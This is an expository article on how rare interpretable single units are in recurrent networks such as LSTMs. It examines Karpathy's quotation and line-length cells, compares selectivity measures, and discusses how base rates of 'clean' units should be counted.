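# Interpretable units in recurrent networks: how rare they are, how they were selected and whether they matter

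## LSTM cells and the few that became famous

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Each number is a unit. Between 2015 and 2019 researchers reported a handful of units whose activity seemed to follow something a person could name. One was high inside quotation marks and low outside them, and another fell steadily as a line of text grew longer. Later finds included a "sentiment neuron" in a model of product reviews and units that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. These units attracted attention because they suggested that people could understand a trained network by going through its parts and writing down what each one does. How far that could work depends on how common such units are and how much the network's behaviour depends on them, and a single striking example can't establish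 either.

Most of the famous examples come from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

### What a recurrent language model computes

A character-level language model reads text one character at a time and, after each character, assigns a probability to every character that could come next. Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) illustrates this with the word "hello" and an alphabet of only h, e, l and o. The word supplies four training examples: "e" should follow "h", "l" should follow "he", "l" should follow "hel", and "o" should follow "hell". The network receives "l" twice and should predict "l" the first time and "o" the second. The current letter is not enough to make both predictions, so the network's state must carry some trace of the earlier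 letters.

In the simplest recurrent network the state is a single vector h, and each step computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh} h_{t-1} + W_{xh} x_t)$$

Here x_t encodes the current character, the two W's are weight matrices, and tanh maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Another matrix turns h_t into a score for each possible next character, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the characters that actually came next, and nobody specifies what any unit should represent.

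This simple design has trouble with long gaps. To learn that an event 80 characters ago matters now, training has to pass a correction signal (the gradient) back through 80 steps. Each step multiplies the signal by the same matrix, so the signal usually shrinks to almost nothing by the end. The LSTM was designed to address this problem.

### One LSTM cell

An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state c, beside the hidden state h. At each step it computes four further vectors, i, f, o and g, from the current input and the previous hidden state, and then updates

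$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$
$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the seventh entry of f affects only the seventh entry of c. Given the gate values, one can therefore follow a single cell with ordinary arithmetic. The entries of i, f and o lie between 0 and 1, and those of g between −1 and 1.

In an LSTM cell, the forget gate f multiplies the old value. Olah's (2015) LSTM tutorial describes a 1 as "completely keep this" and a 0 as "completely get rid of this". The input gate i sets how much of the candidate value g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the stored value c shows up in h. The output gate matters for interpretation because the other cells and the output layer receive h, not c. A cell can therefore hold a value for a long time while its output gate keeps that value from reaching the rest of the network.

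A cell that tracks quotations is easy to build by hand. At an opening quotation mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1 replace the cell's old value with 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0 keep the value at 1 for any number of characters. At the closing mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1 set it to −1. Trained gates only come close to 0 and 1, and the small differences compound. If nothing new is written, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves about a tenth of the value after 230 characters, while a gate of 0.999 leaves about four fifths.

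Even this toy cell does not work on its own. If the text uses the same straight mark to open and close a quotation, the character alone doesn't determine how the gates should be set. The setting also depends on whether a quotation is already open, and the gates have to get that information through h. Karpathy describes a similar case in a model of Wikipedia's source text, where double square brackets enclose a link. One unit switched on inside the brackets, but only after the second "[". He supposed that a different unit counted the brackets. So when one cell clearly displays a feature, other cells may still help compute it.

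### Local and distributed codes

If the quotation cell is the only unit that carries its feature, it is a local code. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. They remarked that this scheme is so natural that many people assumed it was the best way to use parallel hardware. In a distributed code, several units together carry each feature, and each unit helps carry several features. Distributed codes can be far more compact. Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but 1,024 things if each pattern of on and off represents a different one.

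A small example shows how inspecting one cell at a time can miss features that are spread across cells. Let q be +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside, and let e be +1 near the end of a line and −1 near its start. Suppose cell A holds (q + e)/2 and cell B holds (q − e)/2. Cell A is 0 both early in a line inside a quotation and late in a line outside one, and cell B is equally ambiguous. But A + B is exactly q and A − B is exactly e, so the two cells together hold both features in full, even though someone looking at either cell alone could not always identify them.

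An LSTM can use information spread across two cells as easily as the value of one, because its gates and output layer all begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state h. So in 2015 it was an open question whether a network trained on ordinary text would ever develop a single cell that tracks quotations.

### The 2015 experiments

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei of Stanford University trained character-level models on two texts, which they chose from opposite ends of a range of structure. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* provided about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and the Linux kernel source code provided about 6.2 million characters of C, full of brackets, comments and indentation. They compared LSTMs with simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units, using one, two and three layers and up to four sizes.

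The largest one-layer LSTM had 512 cells and about 1.3 million parameters. The deeper models of that size class had the same number of parameters in total, and so fewer cells in each layer. A calculation from the parameter count gives roughly 240 cells per layer for the three-layer model of the novel and roughly 310 for the two-layer model of the kernel. Those two had the lowest test loss among the LSTMs on their respective texts. (Three layers of 512 units each is the size of a separate Shakespeare model in Karpathy's blog post.)

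To look inside, Karpathy and colleagues took cells from their best LSTM for each text and printed passages with every character coloured by tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. The colour thus shows what a cell stores, before the output gate has acted on it. They described five kinds of cell:

- a cell that started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next newline
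- cells that turned on inside quotation marks
- cells that turned on inside the parenthesis after an "if" in the C code
- cells that turned on inside comments and strings
- cells whose activity grew as the code became more deeply indented

Farhadi and Kusupati (2023) were still showing the pictures in a university lecture eight years later, giving each cell its own slide under names such as "quote detection cell" and "code depth cell". Karpathy's May 2015 blog post, which showed similar cells, reached a much larger public. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, recalled that it "went viral" and singled out the part on interpretable neurons as "amazing".

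### What the paper claimed

Karpathy and colleagues claimed less than their paper is known for. They pointed out that anyone can write down weights for a cell that tracks quotations, much like the toy cell above, but to their knowledge nobody had shown that training on real data produces such cells. It was reasonable to doubt that it would, because gradient descent might be too crude a search to find the solution, even though the architecture allows it. They reported that "multiple interpretable cells do in fact exist in these networks", and their few good examples were enough to support a claim of that form.

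The quotation cell in the paper kept its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the network was trained with truncated backpropagation over only 100 steps. This method makes it practical to train on a text of millions of characters. The network carries its state forward without a break, but the gradient reaches back only a fixed number of steps. An error at a closing quotation mark therefore could not directly change how the network handled an opening mark more than 100 characters earlier. The paper hypothesizes that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalize. The update equation makes this plausible, since a cell with its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 does the same thing at the 200th character as at the 50th. However, the paper does not test the hypothesis, for instance by following the cell through training.

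The paper states that the cells "robustly identify" patterns and "reliably keep track" of quotations and comments, but it gives no error rate for any cell. The colours line up with the quotation marks in the passage shown, but that passage doesn't show how often they fail to line up in the rest of the novel.

Some of the measurements covered whole networks. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate in an LSTM had a value below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, which makes them close to perfect accumulators, and no cell had an output gate that was always open or always shut. These counts describe how long cells hold their contents but don't measure whether the contents mean anything to a person.

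The paper also compares the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM did better on the characters that depend on more distant context. In the novel, it had a clear advantage on the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters. In the C code, it did better on closing braces, with the largest gains when the matching opening brace was up to about 60 characters back. The carriage-return result shows only that the network as a whole keeps track of line length, since twenty cells that each held an unclear part of the count would produce the same advantage. The paper nevertheless links the result to the pictured line-length cell, which it says "seems particularly well-tuned" for predicting the carriage return.

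The direct way to connect a cell with a behaviour is ablation, which means fixing the cell's value at zero or some other constant, running the network again and seeing what gets worse. Karpathy and colleagues did not do this for any cell, though they cited studies that had removed gates and connections from LSTMs and measured the overall loss. Karpathy was more willing to say what a cell was for in the blog post, where he wrote that one had become a quote detector because this helped the network with its task. He also called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", explaining that the hidden state is "largely distributed".

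### Three claims

Generalising from the coloured passages to how recurrent networks work involves three different claims.

The 2015 paper set out to support the claim that some units are clean, meaning that their activity over its whole range fits one nameable feature. A single well-documented unit would establish this, if someone has checked it on more than a few passages.

The claim that many units are clean is hard to assess without knowing how many were examined. The two LSTMs behind the pictures had roughly 1,300 cells between them by the calculation above, but the paper does not report how many of these the authors examined or how many they could interpret. Karpathy's blog post gives a figure of about 5% but does not explain how he arrived at it.

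The claim that a network's predictions depend on its easily interpreted cells is causal, so observing activity alone cannot establish it. A cell might track quotations perfectly while a dozen others carry the same information, in which case removing it would change little. It might also store the feature in its cell state c but output very little of it when the feature is needed for prediction. The predictions might instead depend mostly on cells that are too hard to interpret to be shown in a figure.

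## What it takes to call a unit interpretable

Karpathy and colleagues identified their cells by eye, from patterns in coloured text. The advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, coloured text in the same way for LSTMs that translate United Nations documents. They found a unit that responds strongly to a number at the start of a sentence but not to numbers elsewhere, and seems to pick out numbered list items. They remark that it would have been hard to think of a test for this in advance.

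Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022), their survey of methods for interpreting single units, that judging by eye is slow and subjective. Two people can look at a picture in which a cell is blue for most of a quotation and disagree about whether it is a quotation cell.

The alternatives start with labels. Someone marks every character as inside or outside a quotation, and a formula compares the marks with the unit's activity. The simplest is the correlation between the two. Another approach is to pick a threshold, call the unit "on" whenever its activity exceeds it, and treat "on" as a guess that the character lies inside a quotation. Three rates describe the guesses:

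- precision, the share of "on" characters that lie inside quotations
- recall, or hit rate, the share of characters inside quotations for which the unit is on
- false-alarm rate, the share of characters outside quotations for which the unit is on

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

One can also do without a threshold and compare averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience to units in image classifiers:

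$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class.

### One quotation unit, several verdicts

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 characters are inside quotations. Unit A has activity 1 for 1,000 characters, 900 of them inside quotations, and 0 for the rest. Its average activity is 900/2,000 = 0.45 inside quotations and 100/8,000 = 0.0125 outside, so its index is 0.4375/0.4625, or about 0.95. Unit B has activity 1 for 2,400 characters, 1,900 of them inside quotations, and 0 for the rest.

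| Measure | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| Selectivity index | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 45% | 95% |
| F1 score | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Someone who looks at the top three rows will call A the better quotation unit, although it is off for more than half of all quoted text. The index doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the ratio of average activity inside quotations to average activity outside them, which is 36 for A. If A were on for only 4.5% of quoted characters and 0.125% of the others, the ratio would still be 36 and the index 0.95.

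Precision has a different weakness, since it also depends on how common the feature is in the text. If quotations made up 2% of the characters instead of 20%, a unit with A's recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 42%.

The table doesn't show which quoted characters unit A misses. The unit could be on for the first half of each quotation, or for the whole of some quotations and off for others. In the second case, a passage containing only quotations for which the unit is on would make it look perfect.

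Real units can be as patchy as unit A. Bau and colleagues looked in each of 15 translation models for the unit that best predicted whether a word was inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. The F1 scores of these units ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with a median of 0.60. The best units in the three English–Spanish models had mediocre scores, between 0.57 and 0.72, yet the passage the paper prints for one of them looks convincing, with red inside the parentheses and blue outside, much like Karpathy's quotation cell.

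The index is also hard to apply to an LSTM because it assumes that activity is never negative. That holds for the units Morcos and colleagues studied, but an LSTM's stored value, after tanh, runs from −1 to 1. A perfect quotation cell would average +1 inside quotations and −1 outside, and the formula would divide by the sum of the two averages, which is zero. *Feature contamination* (2024), a paper on image models, uses a version that has absolute values in the denominator and compares the top class with the average over all classes. This keeps the result between 0 and 1, but a unit that averages +0.01 inside quotations and −0.01 outside scores almost exactly 1, the same as the perfect cell.

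A statistically significant difference between averages can also be too small to make a unit interpretable. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) describes simulations of 14 networks with random connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells. Selectivity was measured by the AUC, the probability that a cell is more active on a random trial of one kind than on a random trial of the other, with 0.5 meaning no difference. About 36% of the excitatory cells passed a significance test for selectivity, even though the average distance from 0.5 was only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for Unit A. With a text of several million characters, far smaller differences would be significant.

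### Four measures on the same network

The made-up units A and B show that measures can disagree. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, found out how much they disagree in practice. They used AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and recorded the activity of its units for 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They then compared four measures:

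- localist selectivity, which a unit has for a class if its activities for that class don't overlap at all with its activities for other images
- top-class selectivity, the share of a class's images that excite the unit more than any image from any other class does
- precision, here the share of the unit's 100 most exciting images that belong to one class
- the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues

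Every measure except the index can be expressed directly in terms of hits and false alarms. Top-class selectivity is the hit rate at the lowest threshold that produces no false alarms, and a unit is localist if that rate is 100%. Precision on the top 100 images corresponds to a threshold so high that most images in the class may fall below it.

Gale and colleagues found no localist units in the three hidden layers they analysed. Across those layers, the average index ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 and average precision from 9.6% to 15.4%, while average top-class selectivity stayed below 0.25%.

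One unit had a precision of 95%, with Monarch butterflies in 95 of its top 100 images. Earlier work required 75%, so by that standard the unit was a butterfly detector. But its most common response to a butterfly was 0, which it gave to 72 butterfly images, or 5.8% of them. So the class had about 1,240 images, and the 95 in the unit's top 100 were less than 8% of it.

The index often failed to single out one class. In one layer, units scored an average of 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. This is probably because μ_rest averages over 999 classes, most of which barely activate the unit. A unit that responded equally to 50 classes and to nothing else would still score about 0.91. Text has the same problem, because "outside quotations" lumps together all other text. A unit that was on inside every quotation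 and every parenthesis, but nowhere else, would score 0.98 if parentheses made up 1% of the unquoted text.

The index can also be too low. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that is strongly active for everything but always 0.1 more active for one class. A threshold would separate that class perfectly, but the index is only 0.06. They suggest that such faults may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found highly selective units no more important than others in ablation tests.

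Human judgement didn't agree with the formulas either. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly excite a given unit and asked 333 people whether they could see a common object in them. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80% of the raters saw an object for only 4.3% of the units. Even for those units, the object people named matched the class with the highest top-class selectivity about a third of the time and never matched the class with the highest index.

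Gale and colleagues don't claim that their stricter measures are right. AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches had a top-class selectivity of 95.2% but still wasn't localist, because a few goldfinch photographs activated it less than a few photographs of other things did. Calling that unit unselective would be silly. A sensible report on a quotation cell would give both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold or, better, plot all the cell's activations inside and outside quotations so that readers can see the overlap.

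Gale and colleagues contrast AlexNet with small recurrent networks of short-term memory that one of them, Jeffrey Bowers, had studied with other colleagues. Many units in those networks were localist for a particular letter or word. They appeared when a network had to hold several items at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers argues that overlapping patterns blend ambiguously when a network stores several together, and that separate units avoid this. AlexNet only has to identify one image at a time, but it is also much larger than those recurrent networks, and Gale and colleagues accept that size might explain the difference instead.

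Karpathy's LSTM is cited as a larger recurrent network whose printed examples are consistent with fully selective units, but they would also be consistent with a unit like A.

### Cases that a good score does not settle

A unit can score perfectly for the wrong feature if that feature and the right one always occur together in the test text. Bau and colleagues describe an "approximate" year detector, which responds to "2015" but also to "7439th" and "10.15", which have four digits too. In a corpus where every four-digit number was a year, this unit would have perfect precision and recall as a year unit. Sajjad and colleagues point out more generally that searching a corpus can't reveal a feature the corpus doesn't contain. Anyone who calls a unit clean should therefore name the text they checked it on.

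Two features that could explain a cell's activity sometimes go together in nearly all ordinary text. The falling value of Karpathy's line-length cell might track the number of characters since the last newline or the expected distance to the next one. In a novel whose lines are all about 70 characters long, the cell's value would look the same either way. Text with 40-character lines would distinguish the two. At the 30th character, a cell that tracks position would have the same value as in the novel, whereas a cell that tracks the remaining distance would have a lower one, at least after the network had read a few of the shorter lines.

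Ordinary text occasionally separates a feature from its correlates. Bau and colleagues found a verb-tense unit, with an F1 score of 0.56, that was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense ones. It was also weakly positive on nouns such as "videos", so the final "s" evidently has some influence. But it was negative on "held", which has no "-ed" ending, so the unit doesn't only track suffixes. The name "tense unit" fits most of what it does, but not all of it.

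The line-length cell raises another difficulty because its values are graded. Imagine a perfect counter that falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over a 70-character line. A threshold of 0.5 turns it into a detector for the first half of the line and loses the count. Treating each of the 70 positions as a class doesn't help, since the selectivity index is then only 0.34, far below that of unit A. A better measure is the share of the variance in the unit's activity that position explains, which is 100% for the perfect counter. Bau and colleagues used this measure and found a unit in one English–Spanish model for which position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance.

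Even when a feature explains much of a unit's variance, the unit may be tracking something correlated with that feature. For another unit in the same model, position explained 77% of the variance and the identity of the current word explained 48%. These add up to more than 100% because words and positions are related. For example, a full stop usually comes at the end.

### A language with known nesting

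In an artificial language, the right feature is known, whereas in natural text people can argue about what it is. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, trained a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer on strings of parentheses and digits, such as "0(1(22)1)0". The parentheses nest at most four deep, each digit equals the nesting depth at its position, and anyone can compute the correct depth at each character.

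LSTMVis is a tool for finding units that share a pattern. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool lists the units whose activations stay above it throughout. The user can also require that the units be off just before or just after the stretch. The tool then searches the rest of the data for stretches in which many of the same units are on, and displays the best 50 matches next to any labels the user has supplied. If the units track a feature of the selected text, the matches should share that feature.

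Strobelt and colleagues selected the characters "(4", where the fourth level begins. Several units were on, and the matches were stretches of various lengths at level four. One was an empty pair of parentheses, which is useful evidence because it contains no digit 4 that could have switched the units on. But the researchers judged this from the display and don't report how often each unit was wrong, although the known depth would have made errors easy to count. Because they selected a group of units, the result is stronger evidence that the network tracks depth than that any single unit does.

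The threshold also affects what a unit appears to represent. Suppose a cell encoded depths zero to four as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At a threshold of 0.9 it would look like a detector for level four, and at 0.4 like a detector for level two or deeper. Comparing the cell's value with the true depth would avoid this mistake. TOPBOTS's *Exploring LSTMs Tutorial* uses an even simpler language for this kind of inspection. It trains a ten-unit LSTM on strings of up to ten a's, then an X, then the same number of b's, so the correct count is known at every step.

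Strobelt and colleagues also applied the tool to real data. In text and biological sequences, they rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. Music was more regular, and in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, they found single units that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved.

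## How many units are clean

Strobelt and colleagues found that single units with a clear meaning were rare in networks trained on text, but they gave no figure. The best-known figure comes from Karpathy's blog post, where he wrote that a large portion of cells do nothing interpretable, but that about 5% of cells "turn out to have learned quite interesting and interpretible algorithms".

### The 5% estimate

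The post doesn't say which model or models the 5% covers. It describes models trained on Paul Graham's essays, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, an algebraic geometry textbook, Linux source code, *War and Peace* and baby names. The Graham model has two layers of 512 cells, so 5% would be about 51 cells. The Shakespeare model has three such layers, so 5% would be about 77. The academic paper gives no comparable rate. If 5% of the roughly 1,300 cells in the two LSTMs used for its pictures were interpretable, that would be about 65 cells.

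It is also unclear how Karpathy chose the cells he looked at. He says the colours in his pictures of the Wikipedia model show "a randomly chosen neuron", but a few sentences later he describes the four neurons pictured as ones he found and thought were interesting or interpretable, and adds that many aren't. If he arrived at 5% by browsing in the same way, that figure may differ from the share in the whole network.

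To meet the criterion, a cell had to be both "interesting and interpretible". A cell that responded to every letter "e" would be easy to interpret but dull, and Karpathy may or may not have counted it. One of his four Wikipedia neurons is relatively quiet but turns off sharply after the first "w" of "www", and another person might have left it out. The wording also allows for a middle group, since "a large portion" need not mean the other 95%.

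Karpathy's pictures included one of a cell whose function nobody can really make out, according to *LSTM Practical Intuition*, a tutorial on the pictures by the training company SuperDataScience. Readers could see from that picture that such cells existed, but not how many there were.

Karpathy's 5% figure is one person's impression, and nobody could repeat the procedure to check it. It may still be a reasonable guess, because he had trained many of these networks and probably few people in 2015 had looked at more LSTM cells.

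Later papers make roughly the same claim without adding a count. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), a survey, reports that most units in this kind of network have no meaning that is easy to find, except for some that track quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) states that "most units do not have clear interpretations" and illustrates this with a picture of an LSTM's hidden states, which look extremely complex. The claim is plausible, but "most" could mean anything from 51% to 99.9% of units.

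### What a proper count needs

To estimate how many units are clean, one has to draw units at random, or take all of them, and record the failures as carefully as the successes. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish between methods that start with a unit and look for its concept and methods that start with a concept and look for its units. Only the first kind can give a base rate. Someone who searches a network for the best quotation unit may find an excellent one, but learns nothing about the units that were never candidates for any concept.

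Random sampling makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. If 5 units in a random sample of 100 are clean, a 95% confidence interval for the rate in the whole network runs from about 2% to 11%, or about 30 to 145 clean cells in a network of 1,300. A margin of error of one percentage point would require a sample of about 1,800 units from a very large network. Karpathy's two LSTMs had fewer cells than that combined, so rating every cell would be simpler.

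Sampling error may be the smaller problem, though. When clean units are rare, even careful raters can produce a badly inflated count. Suppose 5% of units are clean, and raters accept 90% of the clean ones but also 5% of the others, because people are good at seeing patterns in coloured text. They will accept

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.25\%$$

of all units, and slightly more than half of those will be mistakes. A larger sample doesn't help, as it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

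A control can measure the mistakes. The researcher mixes in displays that should contain nothing to find, for instance units from an untrained network of the same size, and doesn't tell the raters which are which. The share of controls they accept is their false-alarm rate a. Artificial units built to track a known feature, with some noise added, give their hit rate h. If the raters accept a share r of the real units, the corrected rate is

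$$p = \frac{r - a}{h - a}$$

which in the example gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. Researchers who train probes already take a similar precaution. Sajjad and colleagues report that some of them repeat the analysis on randomly initialised neurons, to check that the probe isn't just memorising its task.

An untrained network used as a control will still have some units that respond most to a particular character, such as a closing bracket, because each unit receives the current character directly through random weights. Whether such units should count as clean is debatable, but they can't be evidence that the network learned anything.

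The count also needs a second rater, but the usual measure of agreement, the share of all units on which the raters agree, is misleading when few units are clean. Two people who each mark 5% of units as clean at random will agree on 90.5% of units, nearly always because both said no. The relevant measure is how often they agree about the units that at least one of them called clean.

Finally, researchers have to set the criterion before anyone sees the units. They also have to specify whether raters look at the stored value c or the visible value h, since a cell can be easy to read in one and hard in the other.

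### Counts and single finds in recurrent networks

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) come closest to such a count in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on the first 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, then ran the training text through it again and recorded the five inputs with the highest absolute activation for each unit. About 40 units, or about 16%, showed a pattern that looked meaningful to the eye. That is three times Karpathy's figure, and it has a clear denominator.

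The criterion is lenient in one respect, because it considers only the five contexts, out of more than six million characters, where a unit is most active. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez describe one of their examples as a punctuation unit because it seems to respond to closing punctuation marks. In all five of the top contexts they print, the mark comes straight after a year, as in "in 1921." and "1936-1939)". These contexts fit a punctuation unit and a unit for the ends of dates equally well. Telling them apart would require contexts with weaker activation, such as a full stop after an ordinary word.

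The method is too strict in another respect, because it ranks inputs by absolute value. A perfect quotation cell would have equally extreme values inside and outside quotations, so its top five contexts could come from any part of the text and would look like noise. The 40 may therefore include some units that aren't clean and omit others that are. Without a control or a second rater, it is hard to tell which error is larger.

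Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied one unit more closely. Its activation peaks at the ends of words and also at "it" within "its" and "according" within "accordingly". Three of its five top contexts are words ending in "-ions", so these contexts alone might have suggested a unit for one kind of ending. They concluded that the unit more likely signals the end of a familiar string than simply predicts a space, because across the whole training set its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space.

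*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) cites the work for this unit, describing it as a single cell that tracked morpheme boundaries. (Morphemes are the meaningful parts of words, such as "drink" and "-ing".) That description somewhat overstates the finding. When Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a probe on the whole hidden state to find morpheme boundaries, its F1 score was 69% at places where a word could also have ended, as in "drink+ing", but 28% where no word could end, as in "dis+like". The network mostly represented words, and it represented morphemes to the extent that they look like words.

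Kementchedjhieva and Lopez took the idea of ranking contexts from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). That paper studied a model that read image captions through two recurrent pathways, one that learned to predict features of the picture and one that learned to predict the next word. The paper prints the top contexts for five units in each pathway, including one for home electronics and one for vehicles followed by a verb of motion. It presents these as examples of a general pattern but doesn't report how many units fit it.

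The paper does include one measurement that covers every unit. The researchers calculated the mutual information between each unit's activity and the context, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and took the median over all units in a pathway. Relative to the picture pathway, units in the next-word pathway carried more information about grammatical labels than about particular words. This finding describes typical units, but a unit can carry such information without being clean. In the earlier example of a distributed code, each cell mixed a quotation signal with a line-position signal. If the four combinations of the two are equally common, one such cell still supplies half of the one bit needed to tell whether the text is inside a quotation.

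Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, came close to counting interpretable units but didn't publish a count. They trained word-level LSTMs with 64 units on many languages and found units that respond to determiners, pronouns, prepositions or auxiliary verbs, but they note that not all units have an interpretable pattern. To find units that track how many words the network has read, they calculated a correlation for every coordinate of the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates, or 320 correlations per network. They report only the best correlation in each group of 64. A histogram of all 320 would have shown whether the best one was an outlier or one of many similar values.

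*LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023) found no clean units in a much smaller network, an LSTM with 50 units. The task involved players who reason about each other. A level-1 player responds to an opponent who doesn't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. A separate classifier could extract these levels from the network's state, but when the researchers looked at all 50 units, they saw no obvious match with any variable they expected to matter. They concluded that the units encode the levels jointly. They searched by eye, however, and could have missed a unit that tracks something unexpected.

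Other well-known examples are single finds. UniRep, which Bojar (2019) presents in *Speaking to nature* as a language model for proteins, is a recurrent network that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. Its best-known unit distinguishes helices from sheets, two common shapes into which a protein chain folds. According to *A multitask transfer learning framework for the prediction of virus-human protein–protein interactions*, the network has 1,900 units. Nobody has reported what a check of the other 1,899 would find, so one in 1,900 (0.05%) isn't a base rate. Nor is there a base rate for a language model with 1,300 units in which researchers found two that track grammatical number. They found these by ablation, which identified units whose removal damaged one behaviour, and other units could be perfectly clean without affecting it.

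Some studies have measured every unit the same way instead of judging units by eye. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (2016) trained decision trees to predict individual dimensions of an LSTM's hidden state. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, so a person can read off what a unit does if a short tree predicts it accurately. The share of units that a tree of fixed size predicts to a fixed accuracy would be a usable base rate for clean units.

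*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how long each unit retains earlier context by giving networks the same passage after its real context and after a random one, then tracking how long the unit's activity differed. In both LSTMs and GRUs, few units had long timescales and many had short ones. A cell that tracks whether text is inside quotation marks needs a long timescale, since its value can depend on a mark hundreds of characters back. The best-known interpretable LSTM cells therefore probably come from the long-timescale minority. Only some of that minority will be clean, because a unit can hold a mixture of features for a long time as easily as a single one.

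### Why rates differ so much

Outside recurrent networks, the published share of interpretable units ranges from well under 1% to over 90%. The high figure comes from *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), which studied convolutional networks trained on text. These networks process a sentence with filters that each cover a few neighbouring characters or words. The share was above 90% in every layer and on every dataset.

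The method explains much of this. As Sajjad and colleagues describe it, the researchers took the sentences that activated a unit most, broke them into words and phrases, and built artificial sentences that repeated each one. If the unit responded strongly to these, they credited it with the concept. They allowed up to three concepts per unit and called units non-interpretable if they weren't sensitive to any concept. A unit that responded to three unrelated phrases could therefore count as interpretable, although it clearly isn't clean. Sajjad and colleagues add that the artificial sentences are often ungrammatical, so a unit might be responding to the repetition itself.

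Research on image networks offers a stricter example of a fixed criterion. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), describes Network Dissection, which Bau helped develop. The method marks the parts of images where a unit's activation is in its top 1% and compares them with the areas that a separate program labels as, for example, "plane" or "head". The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Everyone who uses the same score threshold gets the same count of units, without needing raters.

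The threshold wouldn't transfer well to text, however. If a fifth of all characters are inside quotations, a perfect quotation unit would score only 1/20. Its top 1% of activations would all fall inside quotations, but the remaining quoted characters, 19% of the text, would count as missed. Looking only at the top 1% also doesn't show what the unit does the rest of the time, which was the problem with the butterfly unit in AlexNet.

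Some counts for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, meet more of the requirements. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) had people rate randomly chosen neurons without knowing which of two model designs each came from. The raters could quickly form a clear hypothesis for about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models. With an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret, the share rose to about 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

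Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activity, and 1 is a perfect match. A little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

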